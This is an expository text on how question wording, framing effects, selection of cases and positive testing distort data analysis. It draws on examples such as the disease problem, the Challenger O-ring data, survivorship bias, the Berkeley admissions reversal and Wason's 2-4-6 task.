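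Some targets, such as customer loyalty, can't be measured directly even in a small sample. It helps to use several proxies with different weaknesses, such as repeat purchases, complaints and recommendations to friends. If these conflict, the manager has a reminder that none of them is loyalty itself. This may be why Choi and colleagues found less surrogation (treating a measure as if it were the target) when pay depended on several measures.

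A proxy can also stop working after passing the test, particularly once money depends on it. If the garage ties bonuses to ratings, mechanics can earn more by being friendlier, without getting any better at fixing brakes.

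## How the wording of a question shifts the answer

Even when an analyst measures the right thing, the wording of the result can change how people react to it. An operation sounds more dangerous when a surgeon tells patients that 10% of people die than when the surgeon says that 90% survive, although both figures describe the same record.

### Equivalent and loaded wordings

Two wordings of a question are logically equivalent if the answer to either one is enough to work out the answer to the other. "What percentage of patients survived?" and "What percentage died?" are equivalent because the two percentages always add up to 100.

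The question "Why did the new price make sales fall?" contains the claims that sales fell and that the new price was the cause. Asking it will probably produce a list of reasons customers dislike high prices, even if sales fell just as much in shops that kept the old price. "How did sales change in shops with and without the new price?" contains neither claim. Wording can also shift the burden of proof, as when managers wanted proof that a space shuttle launch was unsafe.

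Other wordings contain no claim but draw attention to one side of an issue. For example, a speaker can describe government help for the poor as a humanitarian act or as public expenditure (Kühberger, 2023, *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*). Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% changed the emphasis in this way and only about 20% compared equivalent descriptions.

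People may reasonably change their answer when a question's new wording adds a claim, since the claim could be true. A different answer is much harder to justify when the two wordings are equivalent.

### The disease problem

The best-known test of equivalent wordings comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to choose between two programmes to combat an imaginary disease expected to kill 600 people in the United States. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme, whose outcome was certain. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three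 chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

Both groups had the same choice, because if 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people make risky choices. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life (or dollar) matters a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 feels less good than saving 200 for certain. Likewise, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths feels less bad than 400 certain deaths.

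Kühberger sets out a later version of the theory, in which a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. If people take the probabilities at face value, saving 200 is worth 106 and the gamble is worth 93. When the outcomes are deaths, the certain programme is worth −439 and the gamble −418. The bend in the curve produces this reversal. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, is often used to explain the disease problem, but the 2.25 that represents it in the formula multiplies both sides of the second comparison and so can't change which is larger.

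Splitting a decision into parts can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at the same time. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people, and combine to give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people were shown the combined totals, all of them chose the better option. A company that asks each department separately which projects to fund could make the same mistake, and nobody could detect it from a single department's figures.

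### How large the effect usually is

The disease problem has replicated well, but the gap between the gain and loss wordings is usually about half as large as it was in 1981. In the table, the gain wording mentions lives, money or crops saved, and the loss wording mentions deaths and other losses.

| Participants | Chose the certain option, gain wording | Chose the certain option, loss wording | Gap in percentage points |
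|---|---|---|---|
| 307 students, 1981 | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| More than 40 studies combined, 1999 | 63% | 41% | 22 |
| Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 73.7% | 41.0% | 32.7 |
| Another online panel, after a screening test | 63.7% | 37.1% | 26.6 |
| 118 American adults with four scenarios each, published in 2026 | 76.2% | 52.5% | 23.7 |

The combined studies come from Kühberger's review, and the two online samples come from *Online panels in social science research*. The last row comes from *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026), an experiment with 1,697 people, most of whom read other versions of the scenarios.

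A 25-point gap means at least a quarter of people would choose differently if they read the other version. The share is higher if some people switch in the opposite direction. Many people, possibly most, would make the same choice either way.

Kühberger puts the effect of gain or loss wording at about 0.6 on Cohen's d, between small and large. The figure comes from the Many Labs project, in which many laboratories ran the same experiment and published every result, so selective publication of successes can't have inflated it. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found 0.61 on a similar measure. In the 2025 dataset *Twin-2K-500*, over 2,000 people rated the two programmes on a scale from 1 (strongly favouring the certain one) to 6 (strongly favouring the gamble). The average was 2.85 with the gain wording and 3.84 with the loss wording, and these averages changed little in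 a later wave of the survey.

Kühberger reports average framing effects from 0.16 to 0.91, depending on the study design. But in 2022 DeKay and three colleagues varied the subject, the amounts, the probabilities and the order of the options, and found that the effect persisted through almost all of these changes, with an average gap of about 26 points.

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), human participants could open up to four cards with more information before they chose. In decisions where they opened one card or none, they picked the safe option 69% of the time with the gain wording and 49% with the loss wording. However, participants always saw the gain wording first, in scenarios about an outbreak and a fund, and the loss wording afterwards, in scenarios about a storm and a wildfire. They also opened all four cards less often in the later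 scenarios (34% of decisions, compared with 54%). Some of the 20-point gap in safe choices could therefore be due to the change of topic or to tiredness.

The evidence is much weaker for other equivalent wordings. Describing beef as 80% lean rather than 20% fat, for example, rewords one attribute of one product and involves no gamble. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies of food, in which positive wording had a large effect on people's attitudes (0.82) but almost none on what they intended to do (0.05). Health campaigns that stress the benefits of acting differ very little in persuasiveness from those that stress the dangers of not acting, with effects of about 0.1.

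### Wordings in surveys

Survey researchers have compared wordings since at least the 1940s, and some of their most famous pairs are not equivalent at all.

| One wording | Another wording | Answers | Logically equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the US "forbid" speeches against democracy? | Should it "allow" them? | 46% would forbid, 62% would not allow | Yes, if the only options are to forbid or to allow |
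| "Reducing the voting age from 18 to 16" | "Giving 16- and 17-year-olds the right to vote" | 37% in favour, 52% in favour | The same change in the law, with a different emphasis |
| Does the US spend too little on "welfare"? | Does it spend too little on "assistance to the poor"? | A quarter or fewer say yes, over 60% say yes | No |
| How fast were the cars going when they "contacted" each other? | How fast when they "smashed into" each other? | About 32 mph, about 41 mph | No |
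| Crime as a virus "infecting" a city | Crime as a beast "preying on" it | 56% prefer enforcement, 74% prefer enforcement | No |

People are more willing to say that a government should not allow speeches against democracy than to say it should forbid them, although the two answers mean the same thing. Donald Rugg reported this gap in 1941, and American surveys in the 1970s still found a large one. A likely explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsh, so people without strong views are reluctant to agree to it. They may also be reluctant to say that a government should "allow" attacks on democracy, so they answer no to both questions.

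In a 2015 Ipsos MORI poll described by the Behavioural Insights Team, 56% opposed "reducing" the voting age for the referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union, but 52% supported "giving" younger people the vote. A campaign on either side could therefore have reported public support by choosing the wording that favoured it.

The spending questions come from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, and the figures are from the mid-1980s. "Welfare" refers to particular government programmes that many Americans dislike, while "assistance to the poor" could include school meals or disability payments, so people can want more spending on one and less on the other without contradicting themselves. A council that asks residents whether it should spend more on "benefits" can't treat the answer as their view on helping poor families.

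Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer (1974) showed 45 students films of car accidents and changed only the verb in the question about speed. "Smashed" describes a more violent collision, so students who couldn't judge the speed may have sensibly used it as a clue. But the verb also affected what people later remembered. In a second experiment, the film showed no broken glass, but a week later 16 of 50 students who had read "smashed" said they had seen some, compared with 7 of 50 who had read "hit".

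The crime experiment is the closest to an analyst's situation because both groups received the same crime statistics. Hallsworth, Egan and colleagues report in *Behavioural Government*, written for the Behavioural Insights Team, that the metaphor changed which remedy the students preferred and that researchers found the same pattern with a German version. Similarly, a manager who asks "What is driving the plague of late deliveries?" might look for a source to stamp out, even if the cause is a slow increase in orders.

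### People who analyse for a living

Professional experience does little to prevent this effect. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, gave a version of the disease problem to 2,591 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. The staff had to choose a treatment for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. Only 22% chose the risky treatment when the text mentioned people saved, but 65% did when it mentioned deaths. The result held after Banuri and colleagues allowed for the staff's degree subjects and whether they worked on health.

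The two versions were not strictly equivalent. The gain version mentioned infections and people saved, so a reader could suppose that some of those not "saved" would recover anyway. Banuri and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it would make the gamble more attractive in the gain version, which would reduce the gap. The ambiguity also gives no obvious reason to prefer the certain treatment, because both treatments lead to the same expected number of deaths whatever share of the unsaved would die.

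They also gave the problem to 81 participants at a retreat for the department's economists, who answered alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. Discussion did not reduce the effect. Banuri and colleagues suspect that it helps when a problem has an answer that people can recognise as correct once someone says it. Here, each pair saw only one wording and had no mistake to find.

Politicians react in much the same way. Hallsworth and colleagues collected other researchers' results, including those of Banuri and colleagues. In one experiment, members of the Belgian, Canadian and Israeli parliaments answered the original disease problem, and 42% chose the gamble when the options were worded as gains, compared with 80% when they were worded as losses. An experiment with about 600 Italian public employees gave similar results.

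The effect was much smaller among 1,337 people in Norway, including financial advisers and leaders in a municipality and a hospital. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, gave most of them problems from their own work, such as pension investments or layoffs. Each person saw both wordings and rated the options from 1 (strongly preferring the safe plan) to 9 (strongly preferring the risky one). In all four experiments the loss wording raised the average rating, but only by 0.3 to 0.4 points, less than a fifth of the typical spread between people. The average always stayed on the safe side of the scale. The familiar settings may have weakened the effect, or seeing both versions may have led some people to notice that the choices were the same.

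Website designers often have to decide whether a redesign is needed, a question closer to everyday data work than the disease problem. The Nielsen Norman Group, a consultancy that studies how people use websites, asked designers to imagine a test with 20 users. Gustafson's *Decision Frames* quotes the two versions, in which either 4 of the 20 could not find the search function or 16 of the 20 found it. According to Userpeek, a company that runs such tests, 51% of the designers who saw the failure rate wanted a redesign, compared with 39% of those who saw the success rate. The 12-point gap is about half the usual gap in the disease problem. Whichever version they see, designers might do better to ask what a redesign would cost and whether 20 users are enough to judge by.

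### Losses, totals and rates in data questions

In the designers' case, the number stayed the same and only its description changed. When people write their own questions about data, equivalent wordings can also produce different numbers. Suppose a subscription company started each of the last two years with 1,000 customers, and kept 920 of them in the first year and 900 in the second.

| Analytical question | First year | Second year | Change |
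|---|---|---|---|
| "By what percentage did the number of customers we kept change?" | 920 | 900 | Down 2.2% |
| "By what percentage did the number of customers we lost change?" | 80 | 100 | Up 25% |

If a company starts each year with 1,000 customers and loses 80 one year and 100 the next, losses have risen by a quarter and the number of customers who stayed has fallen by about 2%. Both answers are correct, and anyone who knows the number of customers can work out one from the other. But a manager who hears that losses are up by a quarter will probably react more strongly than one who hears that retention is down by 2%. The manager could avoid this by asking how many of every 100 customers left each year. The answer is 8 and then 10, so the number who left rises by two and the number who stayed falls by two.

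A total and a rate give different information unless the reader also knows the size of the group. Suppose a bank's northern branch has 60,000 customers and 120 complaints, and its southern branch has 9,000 customers and 45 complaints. The answer to "Which branch gets the most complaints?" is the north. The answer to "Which branch gets the most complaints per 1,000 customers?" is the south, with 5 to the north's 2. The total is the right figure for deciding where to put staff who answer complaints, while the rate is better for deciding which branch to inspect. An analyst who asks for "the most complaints" without thinking about the decision has chosen the total by accident.

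Raw counts don't remove the effect of positive or negative wording either. In an experiment from *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, people chose between two drugs after reading either the success rate or the failure rate of scientists' attempts to repeat earlier findings. When 81% of the attempts had succeeded, 90% of people who read the success rate chose the drug called Trocamazor, compared with 49% of those who read the failure rate. The gap was just as wide when the figure was a count, 4 out of 10 (82% and 36%).

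The same experiment suggests that negative wording can keep people from responding to the evidence. Among people who read success rates, the share choosing Trocamazor rose from 62% to 93% as the rate went from 8% to 92%. Among those who read the same evidence as failure rates, the share stayed between 42% and 54%, with no clear trend. Each version had only about 50 readers, so the individual percentages are rough.

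The reference point in a question also matters. Tversky and Kahneman describe a gambler who has lost $140 at the races and is considering a $10 bet that would pay $140. Measured from the present, the bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10. Measured from the start of the day, it offers a chance to break even or a loss of $150, and their theory predicts that people who see it this way will take more risks. Bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, as the theory would suggest. Similarly, sales of 104 are a gain against last year's 100 but a loss against a target of 110. If the theory carries over, a sales team that asks "How far are we below target?" will be more willing to gamble on a big discount than one that asks "How much have we grown?"

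People also value eliminating one risk completely more than reducing their overall risk by the same amount. Tversky and Kahneman mention an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that would cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it less attractive when told it worked in half of all cases than when told it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains. Someone comparing fraud filters could make the same mistake by asking, "Which filter stops all of one type of fraud?" The question sounds demanding, but a filter that stops every fake invoice may prevent no more fraud than one that stops half of all fraud.

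### What a wording reveals about the speaker

All of this treats a change of wording as irrelevant to the decision. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie (2006) objected that wording is often relevant, because speakers choose their words for a reason. As Kühberger explains their argument, people tend to describe something by a property that is higher than they expected. Someone who calls a glass half full was probably expecting it to be emptier. A health official who says that 200 people will be saved may be hinting that this is a good result, and a listener who takes the hint is using real information. On this view, two descriptions are strictly equivalent only if the speaker picked between them at random.

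Kühberger largely agrees and concludes that framing effects don't show that people are irrational. The argument fits the survey examples well, and it also fits the designers, who might reasonably think that a colleague who reports a failure rate is worried about it.

Hints from the speaker can't explain every framing effect, though. No hint could justify the combination of gambles that 73% of people chose, because it is $10 worse in every outcome. Kühberger also describes an experiment with starlings that had learned to expect either one food pellet or seven after pecking a key. When they chose between a certain four pellets and an even chance of two or six, they showed a framing effect similar to that of humans. The birds can't have been inferring a speaker's intentions, although changing what an animal expects is quite different from rewording a question.

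DeKay's 2026 experiment tested a related objection, that the usual descriptions are incomplete. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean "at least 200". DeKay gave 477 people complete descriptions, such as 200 people saved and 400 not saved. With the gain wording, 25.0% chose the gamble, compared with 34.9% with the loss wording. This 9.9-point gap is about two-fifths of the standard 23.7 points. Most earlier studies had found no effect with complete descriptions, but they were small. Missing information could therefore account for more than half of the effect in problems like these, and something else must account for the rest.

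The remaining effect could still come partly from hints in the speaker's choice of words, since "die" sounds grimmer than "not saved" even when both descriptions are complete. Telling people that a coin toss had picked the wording would test this directly, but DeKay's experiment was not designed to do that. We can't tell from this evidence what percentage of the effect Sher and McKenzie's explanation accounts for.

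Wording may also shift answers by affecting which reasons people think of first. Query theory holds that people make a choice by asking themselves a series of questions, and that the earlier questions bring more thoughts to mind. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) combined experiments in which researchers changed the order of people's thoughts. Changing the order reduced the effect of the frame on choices from a Cohen's d of 0.92 to 0.39. Hints from a speaker could also work this way, by suggesting which reasons to consider first.

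Sher and McKenzie's defence is weakest when people question data on their own. An analyst who types "How many customers did we lose?" is both speaker and listener, and learns nothing from the choice of words. A dashboard that opens on "lost customers" is little more informative, because whoever named that figure probably did so before anyone had seen this year's data. A manager who treats the label as a warning is reacting to a naming convention. The defence is stronger when a colleague who knows the data emails a figure, but then the manager can ask whether the colleague is worried.

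## How selection leaves out the cases that matter

An analyst who measures the right thing and describes it in neutral words can still go wrong by looking at the wrong cases. The missing cases are often ones in which nothing happened, because people keep better records of failures, complaints and accidents than of ordinary days.

### The shuttle flights without damage

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned NASA that cold might keep the rings from sealing in time. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) later published the joint temperature and any O-ring damage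 for all 24 earlier flights.

That evening, the managers considered temperature only for flights with O-ring damage. Seven flights had damage in the field joints, which connect the segments of a booster. Their joint temperatures were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F (12 to 24°C). If someone asks "Was it colder on the flights with damage?" and looks only at those seven, they see four cool launches and three mild ones, with no obvious pattern.

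The table adds the other flights. It leaves out a flight in June 1982 whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.

| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 | 16% |

The chance of damage in cold weather is the number of damaged cold flights divided by the number of all cold flights. The list of seven damaged flights gives only the numerator, 4. No cold flight came back undamaged, so the chance was 4 in 4. If another 36 cold flights had come back undamaged, the list would be the same, but the chance would have been 4 in 40, lower than in warm weather.

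The managers could have noticed the problem without knowing how each flight went, by comparing the damaged flights with a list of all launch temperatures. Four of the seven damaged flights (57%) were cold, compared with only 4 of all 23 flights (17%). If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 250 times.

The Commission concluded that damage became almost certain below 65°F, a strong claim to base on four flights. The pattern also depends on which damage and which firings count. If damage to the nozzle joints lower down the booster counts too, 10 of the 19 warm flights had some. Thiokol had also fired eleven motors on the ground, eight of them at 61°F or below, without damaging a field joint. With those tests included, field joints were damaged in 4 of 12 cold firings and 3 of 22 warm ones. Engineers would have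 to judge whether a ground test is a fair comparison for a flight. But Challenger leaked at a field joint in flight, which is a good reason to give the most weight to field joints in flight.

Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, and all seven damaged flights had landed safely. The data gave the managers reason to worry about the cold, but no table could have given them the probability they needed, that of losing the shuttle.

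People still disagree about who should have made the comparison. Edward Tufte, known for his books on displaying data, argued that the engineers had the information but did not display it clearly. According to *Representation and Misrepresentation*, Tufte judged them without being sure of the facts. Max Bazerman, who studies decision making at Harvard Business School, blames the question people asked. In Big Think's *How To Factor in Your Blind Spots for Ethical Decision Making*, he says that someone only had to ask what data would show whether temperature mattered, and that data on the other 17 flights would have been easy to get.

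### Asking for proof of danger

Thiokol's engineers first recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected, and one said he was appalled. Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour, overruled the engineers and came back in favour of launching.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Presidential Commission that it had been up to them "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, said the company had always had to show that it was ready to fly. He realised only days later that the burden of proof had been reversed.

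The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that the seals would fail, because on the morning of the accident five of them didn't. Nobody could have proved that the seals would hold, either, because there had been no flights below 53°F. The decision therefore depended on who had to provide the proof. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* suggests the team should have asked whether it had any evidence that the seals would hold below freezing. That question puts the burden of proof on those who want to launch, as a safety review normally does.

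The missing comparison was not the only failure. The Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. If they had known, they might have stopped it without seeing any table.

### The same decision with racing cars

Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin turned the Challenger launch decision into a business school exercise called Carter Racing, where the racing story hides the link to the shuttle. *NASA, the Space Shuttle Challenger and Decision-making* (2026) explains that students have to decide whether a racing team should compete in an important race, although its engine has failed in 7 of the last 24. In a newer version, *Speed Ventures* (Brittain and Sitkin, 2021), the team could gain a sponsorship worth $1 million a year if it finishes in the top five, or it can withdraw and get back half of its $15,000 entry fee.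 A colleague's data seem to rule out temperature as the cause of the failures.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gave a modified version of the racing case to business students in Paris during a trial of training against bias. Their version included all the races in two charts. One showed the failures at each temperature, and the other showed the races without failure, on a different vertical scale. Together, the charts make it clear that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold on the day of the race. Even so, 72% of the 108 students who had not yet had the training chose to race. Students with better grades or admission test scores were no less likely to do so.

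Every student received both charts, so the trial can't show how many would have asked for the missing races. It does show that having the data isn't enough if people have to combine it themselves. Some students may also have chosen to race because of the money, since racing is the better choice in the case for anyone who thinks failure is unlikely.

### Ignoring evidence that is not on the screen

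In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people allow for evidence they know is missing. Participants at the University of Bonn had to estimate the average of six numbers, drawn at random by a computer from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them at least three more. It showed every remaining number on the side they had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting. After guessing "above 100", they could therefore work out that any hidden number was 50, 70 or 90, which averages 70.

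In one task the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90, which average 110. Participants who guessed "above" saw only the first four, which average 130. Counting each hidden number as 70 gives the right answer, (520 + 140) ÷ 6 = 110. The median answer was 120, halfway between 110 and 130. A control group saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, and its median answer was 110.

Across three versions of the experiment, 150 of 224 participants did not come close to the correct method. Of these, 51 (23% of all participants) averaged only the numbers they could see. Most people who answered consistently either averaged the visible numbers or got it right, and few consistently made a partial correction.

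Poor arithmetic does not explain most of the failure. When Enke asked directly what numbers above or below 100 would average, almost 80% of participants knew. Participants also ignored hidden numbers that the computer had picked at random, so the difficulty was not specific to biased samples. They neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to add up, even though the hidden ones were no harder to work out. A crowded dashboard may likewise make people more likely to overlook the data it leaves out.

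Enke scored each answer from 0 (fully accounting for the numbers participants weren't shown) to 1 (ignoring them). A short hint to pay attention to those numbers cut the median score from 0.50 to 0.10, but the mean only from 0.50 to 0.30, so some people still ignored the hidden numbers. Telling participants the correct answers to earlier tasks did not help. The hint might help dashboard users less, because they may not know the rule that decided what to leave out, or even that there was one.

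### Learning only from survivors

The same neglect distorts what people learn from other people's results. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, ran an investment game in which players could learn from the outcomes of others, and found strong evidence that players ignored selection. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, probably because skilled investors go ahead with fewer bad projects, so the visible results look better than the average opportunity.

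Failed companies disappear from view even more completely. Jerker Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) showed that risky practices can look good simply because the firms that failed while using them are no longer observed.

| Strategy | Firms that closed | Firms that survived | Average result, survivors | Average result, all 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
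| Bold | 70, each losing £5 million | 30, each earning £10 million | £10 million | −£0.5 million |
| Cautious | None | 100, each earning £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |

In a hypothetical industry, 100 firms chose a bold strategy. Seventy of them closed, and the other 30 are now the most profitable firms in the industry. An analyst who asks "What do the most profitable firms in our industry have in common?" will find that they all chose the bold strategy, but a firm that copies them has a 70% chance of closing. Studying the survivors in more detail wouldn't help, because the closed firms are not in the data. The analyst could instead start from a list of the firms that were trading ten years ago and find out what happened to each.

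### A total that reverses

The Challenger managers and the industry analyst were missing cases. An analyst who has every case can still make an unfair comparison if the groups differ in something that affects the result.

In autumn 1973, the graduate school of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell investigated this difference in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975).

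| Department | Men who applied | Share admitted | Women who applied | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women were admitted at higher rates than men in four of the six departments and at slightly lower rates in the other two, yet their overall rate was 15 percentage points lower. Departments A and B admitted most of their applicants, and about half of the men applied to them, compared with 7% of the women.

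A fairer total gives both sexes the same mix of departments. The analyst multiplies the gap in each department by that department's share of all applicants, then adds up the results. Women then have an admission rate of 43% and men 39%. Nearly all of that gap comes from department A.

### Finding biased comparisons automatically

Dashboards make this mistake easy because they often split records into groups and show an average for each. *Bias in OLAP Queries* (Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu, 2018) gives the example of a company choosing between American Airlines and United for business travel from four airports. American has a lower delay rate than United overall but a higher one at each airport, because more of its flights leave from airports with few delays.

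Their system, HypDB, looks for such problems in four steps.

1. It searches for covariates, which are attributes related to the outcome that the choice under study does not affect. The airport is a covariate here. Nobody has to draw up a list, because HypDB infers the covariates from statistical relationships in the data.
2. It tests whether the covariates have the same distribution in both groups. If American and United flew the same proportion of their flights from each airport, the query would be "balanced" with respect to airport. If the distributions differ, HypDB treats the query as biased.
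3. It ranks the covariates by how much of the bias they account for. In the airline example, the airport comes first, followed by the year.
4. It rewrites the query to compare the airlines within each combination of covariates, and then averages the differences, weighting each by its share of the data. This is the same calculation as the fairer total for Berkeley.

After the rewrite, United does slightly better than American. HypDB also calculates a "direct" effect, which removes differences that arise through other factors, such as the destination or the late arrival of a plane. On that measure, the airlines do not differ significantly.

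The distinction between total and direct effects matters for Berkeley too. An airline's name does not determine where an airport is, but an applicant's sex may influence which department they apply to. Bickel and colleagues thought that women's earlier education had steered them towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Splitting by department is the right way to find out whether admissions committees favoured men, but it removes part of the answer to why the university had so few women, and no software can tell which question a user has in mind.

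HypDB can also compare two groups only where the data contain both, as in the shuttle flights. In early 1984, NASA raised the pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, and the Commission linked the higher pressure to more O-ring damage. All the flights before the change were warm, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of cold. Among the 15 later flights, all 4 cold ones had field joint damage, compared with 2 of the 11 warm ones. Leak-check pressure therefore doesn't account for the effect of temperature, although this comparison uses fewer flights.

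The method assumes that the data include every covariate that matters, so HypDB could not correct for an airport that nobody had recorded. It also assumes that the database is a random sample of the cases of interest, so HypDB would not have found the missing flights in a database that contained only the seven flights with damage.

### Records of people someone chose to check

Governments often break the second assumption when they look for fraud, because they know who committed fraud only among the people they investigated. The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, and trained it on records of people it had already investigated. WIRED and Lighthouse Reports described the system in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), two years after the city suspended it.

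In an invented example, two districts have 1,000 welfare recipients each, and 50 in each district break the rules. Officials investigate 400 recipients in the north and 100 in the south, chosen at random within each district, and find 20 cases in the north and 5 in the south. An analyst who asks "Where do we find the most fraud?" will send more investigators to the north, where they will find more cases and seem to confirm the choice.

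Dividing the number of cases found by the number of investigations fixes this, giving a rate of 5% in both districts, but it works only because officials picked names at random. If officials in the south had acted only on tip-offs, their 100 investigations might have found 25 cases, and the south would look five times as bad as the north. The city could compare the districts reliably if it set aside some investigations each year for people picked at random. Many of these would find nothing, but the city needs those results for the same reason that NASA needed the flights without damage.

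### When a partial sample is harmless

Some questions need only one case. The damaged flights alone are enough to show that an O-ring can suffer damage in warm weather, because one of them took place at 75°F, but they aren't enough to show how often this happens.

A comparison doesn't need every case, as long as the sample includes both outcomes. All 16 undamaged flights took place at 66°F or above. A manager who had compared any four of them with the seven damaged flights would have seen that all four launches were warm, and would have had good reason to ask for the rest. Medical researchers do something similar when they compare everyone who has a rare disease with a small random sample of people who don't.

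Missing cases are also harmless if no possible value for them would change the decision. The boosters that sank in 1982 came from a warm flight. Counting that flight, 3 of 20 warm flights had damage if the lost seals were intact, and 4 of 20 if they weren't. Both shares are far below the 4 of 4 for cold flights. A customer survey rarely meets this condition. If 100 of 1,000 customers reply and 80 of them are satisfied, the share of all customers who are satisfied could be anything from 8% to 98%. To narrow that range, the company has to learn about the 900 who didn't answer, for example by telephoning a few dozen of them at random.

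## How existing beliefs make questions one-sided

On the eve of the Challenger launch, managers looked only at the flights with O-ring damage. An analyst with a complete database can leave out just as much data by asking only about cases where a belief predicts a "yes". For example, someone who thinks television advertising works might look up only the sales that followed each television campaign. Psychologists call this a positive test. Many writers treat it as a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence that fits what one already believes. But people also run positive tests on ideas they don't want to defend, and these tests are often the quickest way to find out that an idea is wrong.

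### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter told them whether each set fitted. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up by two.

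One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All four fitted the rule she was trying to find, so she announced that each number was two more than the one before. After hearing that this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. Her fifth announcement, made after she tried 1-4-9, was correct.

Every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so she could have tried any number of such sets without hearing a "no". She did hear one for 12-8-4, but that set goes down, so the answer was consistent with her belief that the numbers went up in equal steps. Only a set that broke her rule but fitted the experimenter's could show her that her rule was too narrow, and 1-4-9 did.

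The six successful students tried an average of 8 sets before announcing a rule, compared with 3.7 for the students who got it wrong. They also heard "no" for 21% of their sets, compared with 4% for the others. Some of those who got it wrong may have been thinking of school puzzles in which a series of numbers has one right continuation. But even just after hearing that their rule was wrong, students chose a next set that still fitted it in 16 of 31 cases.

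Of the 22 students whose first announced rule was wrong, 10 got it right at their next announcement, after the experimenter told them they were wrong. An analyst who concludes from four successful campaigns that only television works gets no such correction from the database.

### When a positive test can expose a mistake

Wason designed the task so that positive tests would fail. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) showed that whether such tests fail depends on how the hypothesis overlaps with the truth. They imagined a manufacturer who believes that only television commercials will sell its products. The table shows what the manufacturer could learn in three possible situations.

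| What really works | Trying another television commercial | Trying something other than television |
|---|---|---|
| Any visual advertising | Always succeeds, so the mistake stays hidden | A magazine advertisement succeeds and exposes the mistake |
| Anything humorous | A serious commercial fails and exposes the mistake | A funny radio advertisement succeeds and exposes the mistake |
| Only prime-time television | A daytime commercial fails and exposes the mistake | Always fails, so the mistake stays hidden |

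The 2-4-6 task is like the top row, because the students' rule was too narrow. If the manufacturer's belief is too broad, as in the bottom row, only positive tests can correct it. The manufacturer doesn't know which row applies, but Klayman and Ha showed that it can still reasonably guess which test to run.

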